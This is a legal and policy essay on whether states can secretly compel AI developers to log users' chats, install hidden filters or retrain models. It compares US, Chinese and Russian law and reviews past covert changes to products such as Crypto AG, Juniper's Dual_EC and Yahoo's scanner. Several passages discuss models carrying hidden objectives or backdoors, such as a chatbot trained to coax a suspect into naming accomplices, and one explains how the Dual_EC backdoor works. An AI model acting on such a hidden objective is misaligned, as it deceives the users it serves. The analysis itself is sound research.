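A 2013 dispute over encryption keys might have settled how much of its own security a company has to give up. Lavabit was a small encrypted email service run by Ladar Levison, and one of its users was Edward Snowden, who had just leaked documents about American surveillance. The FBI wanted to record whom Snowden was writing to and when, and it obtained an order under the law that governs such monitoring and requires technical assistance with it.

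Levison offered to write code that would collect the data for about $3,500, but prosecutors wanted the data in real time and did not trust the offer. They obtained orders for the encryption keys that protected the traffic of all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 users. Levison handed the keys over as 11 pages of practically unusable tiny print. The judge then fined the company $5,000 a day until it supplied them in electronic form, which it did after two days. Levison closed the service but could not tell customers why, because the orders were under seal.

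The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014 without deciding whether the law covered the keys. Levison had not properly raised his main arguments in the lower court, so the judges checked only for obvious error. The Lavabit decision therefore set no rule on what assistance includes. Levison lost the chance to get a ruling partly because he had struggled to find a lawyer in time, and other small companies in sealed cases can lose it the same way.

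### National security letters

The FBI can issue a national security letter without asking a judge. Under the Stored Communications Act, it can use the letter to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not the contents of messages. The letter gives the FBI no power to change a product. The FBI has also sought "electronic communication transactional records", such as email headers. The Justice Department's legal office concluded in 2008 that the statute covered only the first four categories, but disputes continued.

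The FBI can forbid the company from disclosing the letter by certifying that disclosure could cause certain harms, such as endangering national security. If the company objects, the government has to justify the ban in court. A federal appeals court rejected a free speech challenge to this arrangement in 2017.

These letters apply to electronic communication services, and it is uncertain whether a chatbot company is one. A U.S. House of Representatives report describes such a service as one that gives users the ability to send or receive communications. In the early 2000s, courts held that airlines and online shops did not become electronic communication services merely because customers sent them messages through a website. A chatbot company could argue that it too is just one side of a conversation. The government could answer that exchanging messages is the company's whole product, and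 the government's case would be easier if users could also write to each other.

### The All Writs Act

The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Judges can use it to fill gaps in the law, but not to avoid a statute that deals with the same question. The Act contains no secrecy rule, though a judge can seal a case and order the company to keep quiet.

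The main test comes from *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). The FBI had a court order to record the numbers dialled from two telephones in a gambling investigation. The company agreed to identify the wires but refused to lease the lines the FBI needed to install its equipment discreetly. The Supreme Court ruled against the company and considered three main things:

- whether the company was too "far removed" from the case, which it was not, because suspects were using its lines;
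- whether the order imposed an unreasonable burden, which it did not, because the work was small and paid, and the company used such devices itself;
- whether the FBI needed the help, which it did, because it could find no other way to carry out the surveillance.

In 2016, the FBI relied on the same Act to try to make Apple write software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. The government argued that Apple was closely connected to the case because the phone ran only software Apple had approved, and that the burden was modest for such a rich company. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that the burden also included the risk of the software leaking and the demands that would follow from other investigators.

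The FBI eventually bought another tool, which undermined its claim that it needed Apple and left these arguments without a ruling. But a magistrate judge in Brooklyn had already refused a similar request involving a drug dealer's iPhone. He thought that an order could not be "agreeable" to law if Congress had considered granting such a power and declined. He also found that the request failed the New York Telephone factors, though his ruling does not bind other courts.

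An AI company would find it hard to claim that it was far removed from a suspect's conversations on its own servers. Its argument about burden might also be weaker than it sounds, because training a separate copy of a model on a small set of examples can be cheap. The government would have more difficulty showing necessity, because investigators do not need a model trained to report on its user if the company can copy the chats.

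### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act works differently from the surveillance laws. Title I lets the president require a company to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other customers' orders. The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Agencies exercise these powers on the president's behalf, and no judge approves an order beforehand. A company can ask the agency for relief or defend itself in court, but it risks criminal penalties if it wilfully refuses.

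The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds that the text of Title I of the Defense Production Act could support a broad range of actions on AI. It describes ordering companies to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models as an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I. No administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the pandemic, officials used the priority power to speed up production of goods such as masks and ventilators, which companies already knew how to make.

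Under the rules for priority orders, a supplier may reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. An AI company could argue that a model trained to serve a state aim is a new product, and the government could reply that it is the same product with a different specification. The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic raised this question but led to no ruling on it. The National Law Review expects any litigation to be on "similarly untested ground" to Apple's.

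An order for one contract under Title I of the Defense Production Act might not require the president to find that a material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption to the civilian market. The statute requires those findings for control over a material's general distribution in the market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), however, describes all of Title I as unavailable without them.

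Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to require reports on the training and safety testing of powerful models. The government can learn a good deal about a model this way, but it cannot use a demand for information to make a company change the model.

The Act protects some information companies submit, but it does not forbid them from discussing an order. An agency could classify a contract, which would bind staff who had agreed to secrecy in exchange for access. Binding everyone involved in training and releasing a public model would be much harder.

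Most of the Act's powers expire on 11 December 2026, according to *Division A*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the stopgap budget bill that President Trump signed in September. If those powers lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, although they can arguably still place orders under existing ones. A bill that passed committee 41 to 0 would extend the Act to 2031 and restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, disasters and public health emergencies.

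### Is retraining a model compelled speech?

The First Amendment generally stops the government from making people express its views. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto on his licence plate. Apple relied on this line of cases in 2016. It argued that programmers express ideas in code, and that the FBI was asking it to write code it considered wrong and dangerous.

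Courts have agreed that computer code can be speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed a ban on posting code that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the code did. The Justice Department made a similar argument against Apple, saying that Apple's software would perform a function on one phone and would not convey a message to the public. This argument seems strong for logging, because few people would say that a company expresses an opinion when it copies a conversation to a server.

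A developer's First Amendment argument is much stronger when the government wants to change the model's answers. A chatbot that defended a war on official orders would present the state's view to the public as the company's own product. The Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) also helps the developer, because the majority regarded a social media platform's choices about which posts to show as expressive. A developer could argue that deciding how its model discusses politics involves similar choices. If a court agreed, the government would need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored order, and few orders to slant political answers could meet that test.

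To claim First Amendment protection for a chatbot's answers, a company would first have to show that they are its own speech. Its employees don't write the answers and often can't predict them. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the First Amendment analysis of content moderation might change if a platform left those decisions to an AI tool. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

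Even if that view prevailed, the company could point to the choices its staff made in training. Users could also argue that a hidden filter on a political subject violated their right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has recognised, but they would first have to find out about the filter.

### Searches, secrecy and due process

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a federal appeals court held in 2010 that it generally requires the government to get a warrant before reading someone's email, even when a company stores it. There is a good argument that chatbot conversations deserve the same protection. The government could argue that users gave up their privacy by sharing the text with a company. Courts have accepted that argument for bank records, but it is much weaker for private conversations.

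Foreigners abroad generally have no Fourth Amendment rights, which is a large part of the legal case for section 702. The amendment also offers little protection against a slanted model, because a chatbot that praises a government policy does not search anyone. It would be more relevant to a chatbot trained to examine every conversation and report suspicious users. Critics would compare such a chatbot to the general warrants that the amendment's drafters wanted to ban, as they did when Yahoo scanned its customers' email for the government.

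Apple also argued that due process barred the government from conscripting an innocent company to do work it found offensive. This argument is probably weaker than the speech argument. In *New York Telephone*, the Supreme Court accepted that companies can be required to help, at least when the job is small and the government pays. Retraining a flagship model would take far more work, and no court has decided how much help the government can compel.

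Secrecy also creates a fairness problem, because a judge may hear only from the government before signing an order. The company can usually object afterwards, but the user does not know the order exists. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would certainly intercept their communications. Users who only suspected that a chatbot was logging or steering them would have the same trouble.

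### One user, one filter and one retrained model

Suppose an American company hosts a popular chatbot, and a government agency wants the company to (a) secretly log one user's chats, (b) install a hidden filter that blocks questions about a planned protest, and (c) retrain the model to defend a military campaign. The table shows which of these actions the agency could probably compel under each legal instrument.

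| Instrument | (a) Log one user's chats | (b) Install a hidden filter | (c) Retrain the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 directive | Yes, if the user is a foreigner abroad | No, blocking does not collect communications | No, for the same reason |
| Wiretap order | Yes, with probable cause | No, it would also interfere with the service | No |
| National security letter | At most, basic account records | No | No |
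| All Writs Act | Possibly, to help carry out a warrant | Very unlikely, since no warrant authorises it | Very unlikely |
| Defense Production Act | No, it does not replace a warrant | Very doubtful | Very doubtful for the public model, arguable for a separate government version |

The main dispute over logging concerns companies that have designed their services so that they cannot read the chats. The surveillance laws require "assistance", which the government could argue includes changing the design for one target. The company would cite CALEA and the Brooklyn ruling. A company that can already read the chats has little to argue except that the statute does not cover it or that the order is invalid.

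A directive might be able to require a filter that selects messages instead of blocking them. It could require a company to pick out a foreign target's messages, because that is part of collecting them. Lawyers would disagree about whether it could require a tool that searches every user's chats to find those messages. The protest filter has no such connection to surveillance. It would also suppress lawful speech, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf.

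A harder version of (c) is that investigators with a wiretap order might want the model to coax a suspect into naming accomplices. They could call this technical assistance, and courts have long allowed police to use deceptive informants. The company could answer that intercepting a conversation does not include writing one side of it. The company's reading seems better, since a chatbot that works for the police no longer provides quite the service the suspect signed up for. No known ruling decides the question.

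The Defense Production Act gives the government its best argument for (c), but mainly for a model that officials buy for their own use, where everyone involved in the purchase would know what the model was for. To change the version the public uses, the government would have to read a law about supplying national defence as giving it power over what companies tell their customers. The speech argument against the government would be strongest here, and the government would also face a 1991 law that forbids covert action intended to influence American politics or public opinion.

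A company could agree to some of this without an order. The Stored Communications Act generally bars the providers it covers from voluntarily giving customers' messages to the government, with exceptions such as emergencies. It has no similar rule against slanting a model's answers, so for (b) and (c) an agency would probably find it easier to persuade a company than to compel it.

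## Chinese and Russian law: duties to assist the state and rules on model output

Chinese law treats the two parts of the interior ministry's order separately. A general duty to help the intelligence services could cover handing over the names of users who ask about the protest movement, while published rules on generative AI govern what a chatbot may tell them. Russia's security service has gone further on surveillance by connecting its own equipment to the networks, but Russia has far fewer rules on chatbots.

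### The duty to assist intelligence work

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017, and several foreign governments have cited it when restricting Chinese technology. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, translates article 7 as a rule that any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". Organisations and citizens must also protect any intelligence secrets they know about. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand "needed support, assistance, and cooperation". Unlike Australia's scheme, the law does not list the kinds of help an agency can ask for, and it leaves "intelligence" undefined.

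Under Articles 28 and 29 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), anyone who obstructs intelligence work or leaks related state secrets can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the conduct is a crime. Tanner points out that the law does not distinguish obstruction from a simple failure to help. An engineer who declined to alter a model would not know in advance whether the refusal counted as obstruction.

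Other Chinese laws add narrower duties. Article 41 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) requires telecoms and internet companies to give "necessary support and assistance" when state security officers investigate espionage. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to cooperate with the police and state security. According to the US government's counterintelligence centre (NCSC, 2023), companies must also report software vulnerabilities to the authorities, and may not publish them or share them abroad until officials have assessed them. If a developer found a backdoor in its own model and officials treated it as a vulnerability, the state would learn of it before users did.

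Like the British powers, these duties fit secret logging better than steering. The first articles of the National Intelligence Law describe intelligence work mainly as collecting information to support state decisions, which is different from persuading people to stay away from a rally. An agency could still argue that the steering helped it prevent a risk to national security, and the company would find little in the law's text to rebut that argument.

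### Offensive and overseas demands

Lawyers disagree about whether article 7 obliges companies to help with spying or only to help catch spies. Tanner thinks the law moved from "defense" to "offense". The 2014 Counterespionage Law required citizens and companies to prevent espionage, whereas the 2017 law obliges them to support the state's intelligence gathering, and article 10 lets agencies work at home and abroad. Gu Bin, a law scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, has replied that intelligence work under the law must be defensive. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, made a more detailed case for the defensive reading in 2024, relying on article 11, which directs agencies to collect information about foreign-linked conduct that harms China's security or interests. He also doubted that article 7 was meant to make people take an active part.

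Article 11 narrows the law somewhat, though perhaps not by much. Officials who believed that foreigners were funding the protest movement could easily apply the article to its supporters.

The Chinese government reads article 7 together with article 8, which requires intelligence work to follow the law and respect human rights. Foreign Ministry spokesman Geng Shuang gave this reading in February 2019, after US vice-president Mike Pence alleged that Chinese telecoms companies had to open their networks to Beijing (China Daily). Zhang Yesui, a spokesman for the legislature, told reporters that the government was not using Chinese companies to gather other countries' military or political information (Crismundo, *Chinese gov’t says it won’t use firms to gather intelligence*).

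Officials have since given the same assurance about AI. When South Korea alleged in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without consent, the Foreign Ministry said China had never required companies to collect or store data unlawfully and never would, according to MLex's *China denies data collection, storage requests amid South Korea's DeepSeek allegations* (2025). Three months earlier, the ministry had similarly ruled out demands for data located overseas "in violation of local laws", as quoted in Global Times' *China never requires firms, individuals to legally supply data gathered abroad* (2025).

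Both promises depend on what counts as unlawful. A demand that satisfied article 14 would be lawful in China, so the first promise does not exclude it. The second is stronger because it defers to the other country's law, but it covers data, not changes to a product. Pekingnology's *China has promised not to ask Chinese tech companies for overseas data* includes a broader pledge, under which technology companies should not install backdoors "to illegally obtain users' data, control or manipulate users' systems and devices". This comes closer to ruling out a hidden objective, but it is a diplomatic commitment, and a company could hardly use it to refuse an order from the Ministry of State Security.

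The duty's reach outside China is also disputed. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, concludes that it covers Chinese citizens living abroad and foreign companies' branches in China, but not the foreign parent companies. She thinks a Chinese parent company could instruct its foreign subsidiaries to cooperate, and could make this easier by putting Chinese nationals in charge of them. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling, in *Applicability of Chinese National Intelligence Law to Chinese and non-Chinese Entities* (2019), also found that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could be covered, but cautioned that it had read an English version literally and had not interpreted the law as a Chinese court would. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that its foreign subsidiaries and their staff abroad were outside the law's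 territorial jurisdiction.

Even the drafting history supports two readings. An earlier draft listed "enterprises" among those required to help, but the final text mentions only organisations and citizens. Tanner sees this as a partial retreat by the drafters, while Carlsson thinks they chose the general word to cover every type of organisation.

The law's wording may matter less than the debate over it suggests. Carlsson sees the law as confirming an existing practice, and says the way power works in a one-party state makes official demands hard for people and companies to resist. Daum reads article 7 much more narrowly, but also accepts that a company could not meaningfully resist a direct request from the security services. No demand to an AI developer under article 14 has become public, so outsiders cannot check either reading against a real case.

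### The rules on chatbot answers

China's main rules on chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, pornography, and harmful falsehoods. Companies must also work to prevent discrimination when they choose training data and design algorithms.

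Under other articles, a provider that finds illegal output must stop it, retrain the model where necessary and report to the authorities. Regulators can ask a provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Providers must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. If the protest movement was illegal, the ministry could therefore get some of the names it wanted under this published rule, without a secret order.

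Any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file with the regulator. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had done so, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which call a model that someone else has filed, had completed a simpler local registration. Each product must prominently display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

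### How a developer passes the test

A national standard, in force since November 2025, sets out how companies should test a model before filing. Its GB/T label marks it as recommended, but the government designed it to support the filing process, so a developer that ignored it would take a considerable risk. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among the organisations that drafted it.

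The standard names 31 risks. The first eight closely follow the bans in article 4, and the next nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services. A developer meets the numbers in roughly this order:

| Stage | What the company prepares or samples | Pass mark |
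|---|---|---|
| Choosing data sources | A random sample from each source, before and after collection | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtering the training data | At least 4,000 items of each type by hand, and at least 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| Building a keyword library | At least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | None |
| Testing answers | A bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly, with at least 1,000 drawn for human checks and 1,000 for software checks | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
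| Testing required refusals | A bank of at least 500 questions, with at least 300 drawn | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Testing required answers | A separate bank of at least 500 questions, with at least 300 drawn | The model refuses at most 5% |

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any other software has processed it. A company whose model freely criticises the government therefore has to change the model itself to pass, because a strict filter around it would not count. The standard suggests fine-tuning on examples that trained staff have labelled for safety. At least one reviewer must approve each example.

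In the last row of the table, the questions a model must answer include ones about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". If the company draws 300 of them, the model can refuse no more than 15. A developer therefore cannot avoid risk by having the model refuse everything about Chinese politics. It has to train the model to answer such questions acceptably, which probably pushes developers towards slanted answers more than a simple ban would.

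It is unclear how strictly these requirements are applied. CSET doubts that the tougher ones are enforceable, given how quickly Chinese companies compete and release new models.

### What stays private, and why users abroad may not know

The Interim Measures, the 31 risks and the pass marks are public, but each company has its own keyword lists and question banks, which it does not have to publish. The standard requires at least 10,000 keywords, including 200 for each of the first eight risks and 100 for each of the nine forms of discrimination. The company decides how to choose the remaining 7,500 or more. It does not have to publish its fine-tuning examples either, which would show more exactly what it taught the model to avoid or favour.

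Regulators' instructions are even harder to see. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first official review for no clear reason and had to ask other companies what to change. The Global Network Initiative describes informal pressure on a different matter, with Chinese officials pushing companies to buy locally made AI chips. Even published requirements can appear late. The government issued the testing standard in April 2025, but the standards committee did not upload it until the end of June.

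The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt developers that do not offer such services. A Chinese company could legally train a separate model for foreign users, but that costs money, and a company that publishes its weights may publish the model it trained for the home market. If a Brazilian firm builds a tutoring app on those weights, the app's users will see no filing number, and the firm may never have heard of article 4. The trained behavior is still in the weights, and outside testers have found refusals and slanted answers in Chinese models used abroad.

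Whether this amounts to a hidden objective depends on what the developer discloses. If the developer stated in the documentation that it had trained the model to meet Chinese content rules, the Brazilian firm could test for the effects or choose another model. If the developer described the model only as safe and helpful, the model would have an undisclosed aim, even though that aim came from a published rule. Such a model would still be very different from one that looked for ways to serve the Chinese state.

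The standard also directs developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and to remove any they find, by fine-tuning or other means. It makes no exception for backdoors ordered by an intelligence agency, so a company under such an order would have to break the standard or leave the backdoor out of its inspection records.

### Russia's direct access

Russia's system for intercepting communications, known by its Russian initials SORM, began with telephones in the 1990s and later expanded to the internet. A telecoms company pays for and installs approved equipment and connects it to a control centre of the FSB, the domestic security service. Officers can then select a target and collect the traffic themselves. They need a court order to read or listen to the content, but they do not have to show the order to the company.

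The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) that these arrangements violated the right to privacy. The judges considered direct access particularly open to abuse because the company cannot check whether an order exists. With direct access, the company's staff also usually don't know about individual interceptions, so they can't leak them.

A 2016 package of amendments, known as the Yarovaya law, added data storage requirements. Telecoms companies must keep the content of calls and messages for up to six months and records of who contacted whom for three years. Online services on a special government register must also store content for up to six months, give the FSB whatever it needs to decode encrypted messages, and avoid revealing investigators' methods.

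In 2017 the FSB demanded such decoding information from the messaging app Telegram for the accounts of six users. Telegram refused and lost a challenge in Russia's Supreme Court. Russia blocked the app from 2018 to 2020, though many Russians kept using it. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it would weaken security for every user. Russia had by then left the European Convention on Human Rights.

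The register covers services that receive, transmit or process internet users' electronic messages, which is broad enough to include a hosted chatbot or an email agent. As under British law, a published model that people run on their own machines is much harder to fit into the definition.

Russia appears to have had no general law on chatbot answers in force by late 2026, and no filing system like China's. Its ordinary speech laws still apply, including the 2022 ban on "false information" about the armed forces, and they give any Russian developer a strong reason to train its model to be careful about the war in Ukraine. A 2023 law requires services to publish how their recommendation algorithms work and lets the regulator inspect them, but it was written for news feeds and shops. The government also owns just over half of Sberbank, which develops the chatbot GigaChat, so it can quietly ask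 for changes as majority shareholder without using surveillance law.

### Approval, appeal, publicity and reach

| | China | Russia | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent approval | None required for a demand under article 14 | A court order to read content, which the company does not see | A judicial commissioner approves each notice | A judge for each wiretap; yearly court review of procedures under section 702; none for a Defense Production Act order |
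| Right of appeal | Complaints about abuse, but no set way to suspend a demand | Domestic courts | Review of the notice, then a tribunal | Federal courts, or the surveillance court |
| Publicity | Content rules and filed services public; intelligence demands secret | Laws and the register public; interceptions hidden even from the company | Law public; notices secret by default | Law public; many orders secret, with some rulings and statistics released |
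| Reach abroad | Chinese citizens abroad; foreign subsidiaries disputed | Foreign services with users in Russia, on pain of fines or blocking | Foreign companies serving Britain, with limited enforcement | American companies, including data they store abroad |

China's law requires "strict approval procedures" for technical surveillance but does not mention a court. A corporate security specialist whom Tanner cites feared that officers could turn up at an office in Beijing, show their badges and demand technical help. In Britain, the home secretary would first have to put the case to a judge for review. The judge might well approve secret logging, so this review matters most for unusual demands, such as retraining a model to discourage protest.

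Companies have fought American and British government demands in court and sometimes won. Article 27 of China's National Intelligence Law lets people report agencies that exceed their powers, and forbids retaliation against people who make such reports. But Tanner found no procedure for suing or for pausing a demand, and he noted that 2016 rules let the authorities punish Chinese lawyers for statements they consider a threat to national security.

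China's rules are more public than Britain's, at least those on the content of answers. A researcher can look up the political subjects that Chinese regulators care about and test a model on them. If Britain used a national security notice to slant a chatbot, the researcher would have no published list to start from.

Whether a law applies abroad matters less for changing a model during training than for obtaining stored data. Chinese officials might need to rely on the disputed reading of article 7 to obtain conversations from a server in Frankfurt. To change a model being trained in Hangzhou, they would only have to approach a company and engineers under Chinese jurisdiction, and the company would then export the altered model itself. US and British officials would be in the same position with models trained in California or London.

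## Secret changes to telecoms and encryption products

No secret order to an AI developer is publicly known, so the best evidence of what happens after a state secretly changes a product comes from telephones, email and encryption. In six well-documented cases, a product that customers thought was ordinary contained a way for someone else to read their communications. Yahoo is the only case in which a secret legal demand on one company clearly produced the change. In the others, a state owned the manufacturer, influenced a technical standard, or relied on general rules about wiretapping and content.

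### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encoding machines to governments. Daily Sabah (2020) reports that it sold to some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, while the historians Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring say more than 60. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, each owned half of the company from June 1970, and the CIA owned all of it from June 1994. The two agencies bought it through intermediaries, and almost none of its employees knew who the owners were.

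Ownership gave the agencies more control than a legal order could have. According to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Daily Herald, the CIA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed the company's technology, sabotaged its algorithms, helped decide whom it hired and chose which countries its salespeople approached. In 1977 the company fired Peter Frutiger, an engineer who had fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines, after American codebreakers complained that they could no longer read Syrian messages.

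Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman in 1992, and reporters published parts of the story over the next few years. Several governments suspended or cancelled contracts, but Iran soon went back to buying the machines. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) recounts how journalists from Germany, Switzerland and the United States published the full account in February 2020, drawing on a classified CIA history. That history suggests that as many as five or six countries may have read the traffic, so the two owners probably shared their access with allies.

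### Dual_EC and the Juniper break-in

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess. Products make these keys with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that expands a small secret number, called its *state*, into a long stream of unpredictable numbers. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST recommended several generators, including Dual_EC, which the NSA had designed.

Dual_EC uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. If the current state is s, and x(·) means a point's first coordinate, the generator computes:

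- an output, r = x(sQ);
- the next state, s′ = x(sP).

Suppose that whoever chose Q knows a number d such that P = dQ. They can work out the point sQ from r and multiply it by d to get sP, which gives the next state and therefore every later output. Dual_EC omits two bytes of r from its output, so they have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed out this weakness in the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator in 2007, but they could not tell whether anyone had d, the secret number needed to exploit it. In September 2013 the New York Times, using documents from Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then withdrew its recommendation of the generator.

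By then Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, had been using Dual_EC for five years in devices that protect companies' internal traffic. Juniper said this was safe because it had generated its own Q and passed Dual_EC's output through a second generator. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reverse-engineered dozens of versions of the software and found that the second generator never ran, because two routines shared a loop counter. The 2008 release that added Dual_EC also lengthened a random number that the device sends unencrypted at the start of each connection. It went from 20 bytes to 32, which is enough for an eavesdropper to recover Dual_EC's state, since that takes about 26.

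In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with another. Anyone who knew the d that matched the new Q could then decrypt traffic from the affected devices, whose users included the US federal government. Juniper announced in December 2015 that an internal review had found unauthorised code. Its initial fix restored the old Q, and it did not promise to remove Dual_EC until after the press had covered the researchers' findings.

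Juniper has never explained how it generated its own Q, and Checkoway and colleagues could not tell from the software why the company had adopted Dual_EC. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the use of Dual_EC, and that the intruders belonged to a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. If so, the Pentagon used its purchasing power as a large customer to get the algorithm into Juniper's products, and a rival state then exploited it.

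### The tapping of Greek officials

Telephone companies in many countries have equipment that lets the police listen to a suspect's calls with a warrant. Ericsson, which made Vodafone Greece's telephone switches, supplied this function as two programs, one that copied the calls and one that let staff enter warrants and kept a list of them. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reports that a 2003 upgrade gave Vodafone the copying program but that the company had not bought the warrant program. Its network could therefore tap calls without producing the list that an auditor would normally check.

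In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, someone installed hidden software on three of the switches. It used the copying program to send copies of calls from about 100 phones to other mobiles. The targets included the prime minister, several ministers, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. The software had about 6,500 lines of code and removed itself from the list of running programs. An operator could turn off the switch's transaction log by typing six spaces after a harmless command.

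In January 2005, the intruders updated the software and accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to look into the failures, and Ericsson reported the hidden software on 4 March. Vodafone's chief executive had technicians remove it within days, which probably warned the intruders. The company also lost access logs and destroyed the visitor books for the period. The Greek government told the public in February 2006, and a regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million.

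Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who was responsible. According to a later account reposted in askhoma's *So, it was the NSA in the Greek phones all along* (2015), the NSA installed the taps with secret Greek approval to protect the Olympics, then used them to spy on Greek officials. The repost offers little evidence. If the account is right, Greece agreed to a temporary secret change and then lost control of it.

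### TOM-Skype's hidden logging

People in China used a special version of Skype from a joint venture between Skype and a Chinese company, TOM Online. By 2006 users knew that it blocked messages containing certain words. Skype said that the software discarded those messages without sending them anywhere, and that "full end-to-end security is preserved".

*Breaching Trust* (Villeneuve, 2008) showed that this was untrue. When a chat contained a listed word, the program uploaded the message to one of eight servers in China, along with the username, internet address and time. The servers were open to the public and also held the key for decrypting the files. Two months of logs contained 166,766 different messages from 44,254 usernames, including those of ordinary Skype users who had chatted with someone on the Chinese version.

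Many of the messages mentioned Taiwanese independence or the banned Falun Gong movement, but others consisted only of "thank you" or a smiley face. Villeneuve suspected that the program was logging particular people as well as particular words. He could not prove that the government was using the data, and no order to TOM Online has become public.

The Chinese authorities may never have given TOM-Skype a detailed order. *Chat program censorship and surveillance in China*, by Crandall, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, compared TOM-Skype's keyword lists with those of another Chinese chat program and found that the two programs shared only 138 of 4,256 keywords. The researchers inferred that the authorities had not given the companies a common list, and that each company had interpreted general instructions for itself.

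The logging also continued after it was exposed. By the end of 2011, newer versions of TOM-Skype had almost stopped blocking messages but still had keyword lists for surveillance. This made the logging harder to notice, because users' messages now arrived as normal.

### Yahoo's email scanner

In 2015 Yahoo's engineers wrote a program that searched all email arriving in hundreds of millions of accounts for a set of characters supplied by US intelligence officials. The program stored matching messages for officials to retrieve. Reuters broke the story in October 2016, and Fortune covered it in *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions* (2016). Yahoo called the report "misleading" and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems", which left open whether it had existed earlier.

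Emptywheel's *The Yahoo Scan* (2016) describes two differing accounts of the legal basis. In one, Yahoo received a directive under section 702. In the other, from the New York Times, the surveillance court issued an individual order to look for a digital "signature" linked to a state-backed terrorist group. The Times also reported that Yahoo was under a non-disclosure duty, according to Stanford Law School's summary.

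Intelligence officials said that Yahoo only had to adapt its existing filters for spam and child pornography. In Fortune's *U.S. Pressed to Disclose Secret Court’s Order on Yahoo Email Search* (2016), three former employees said instead that the scanner was a module attached to the core of the servers' operating system, far below the software that sorted mail, where it was hard to find and understand.

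Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and its general counsel had not told the company's security team about the scanner. The team found it within weeks and at first thought hackers had broken in, but closed its investigation when it learned that Mayer had approved the program. The security chief, Alex Stamos, resigned and told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails.

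### Salt Typhoon and the wiretap systems

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that works for the Chinese government. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the group had broken into AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, and may have spent months inside the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps (Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024)). Unlike the other changes described here, these systems were never secret, because CALEA, a 1994 law, required carriers to build them.

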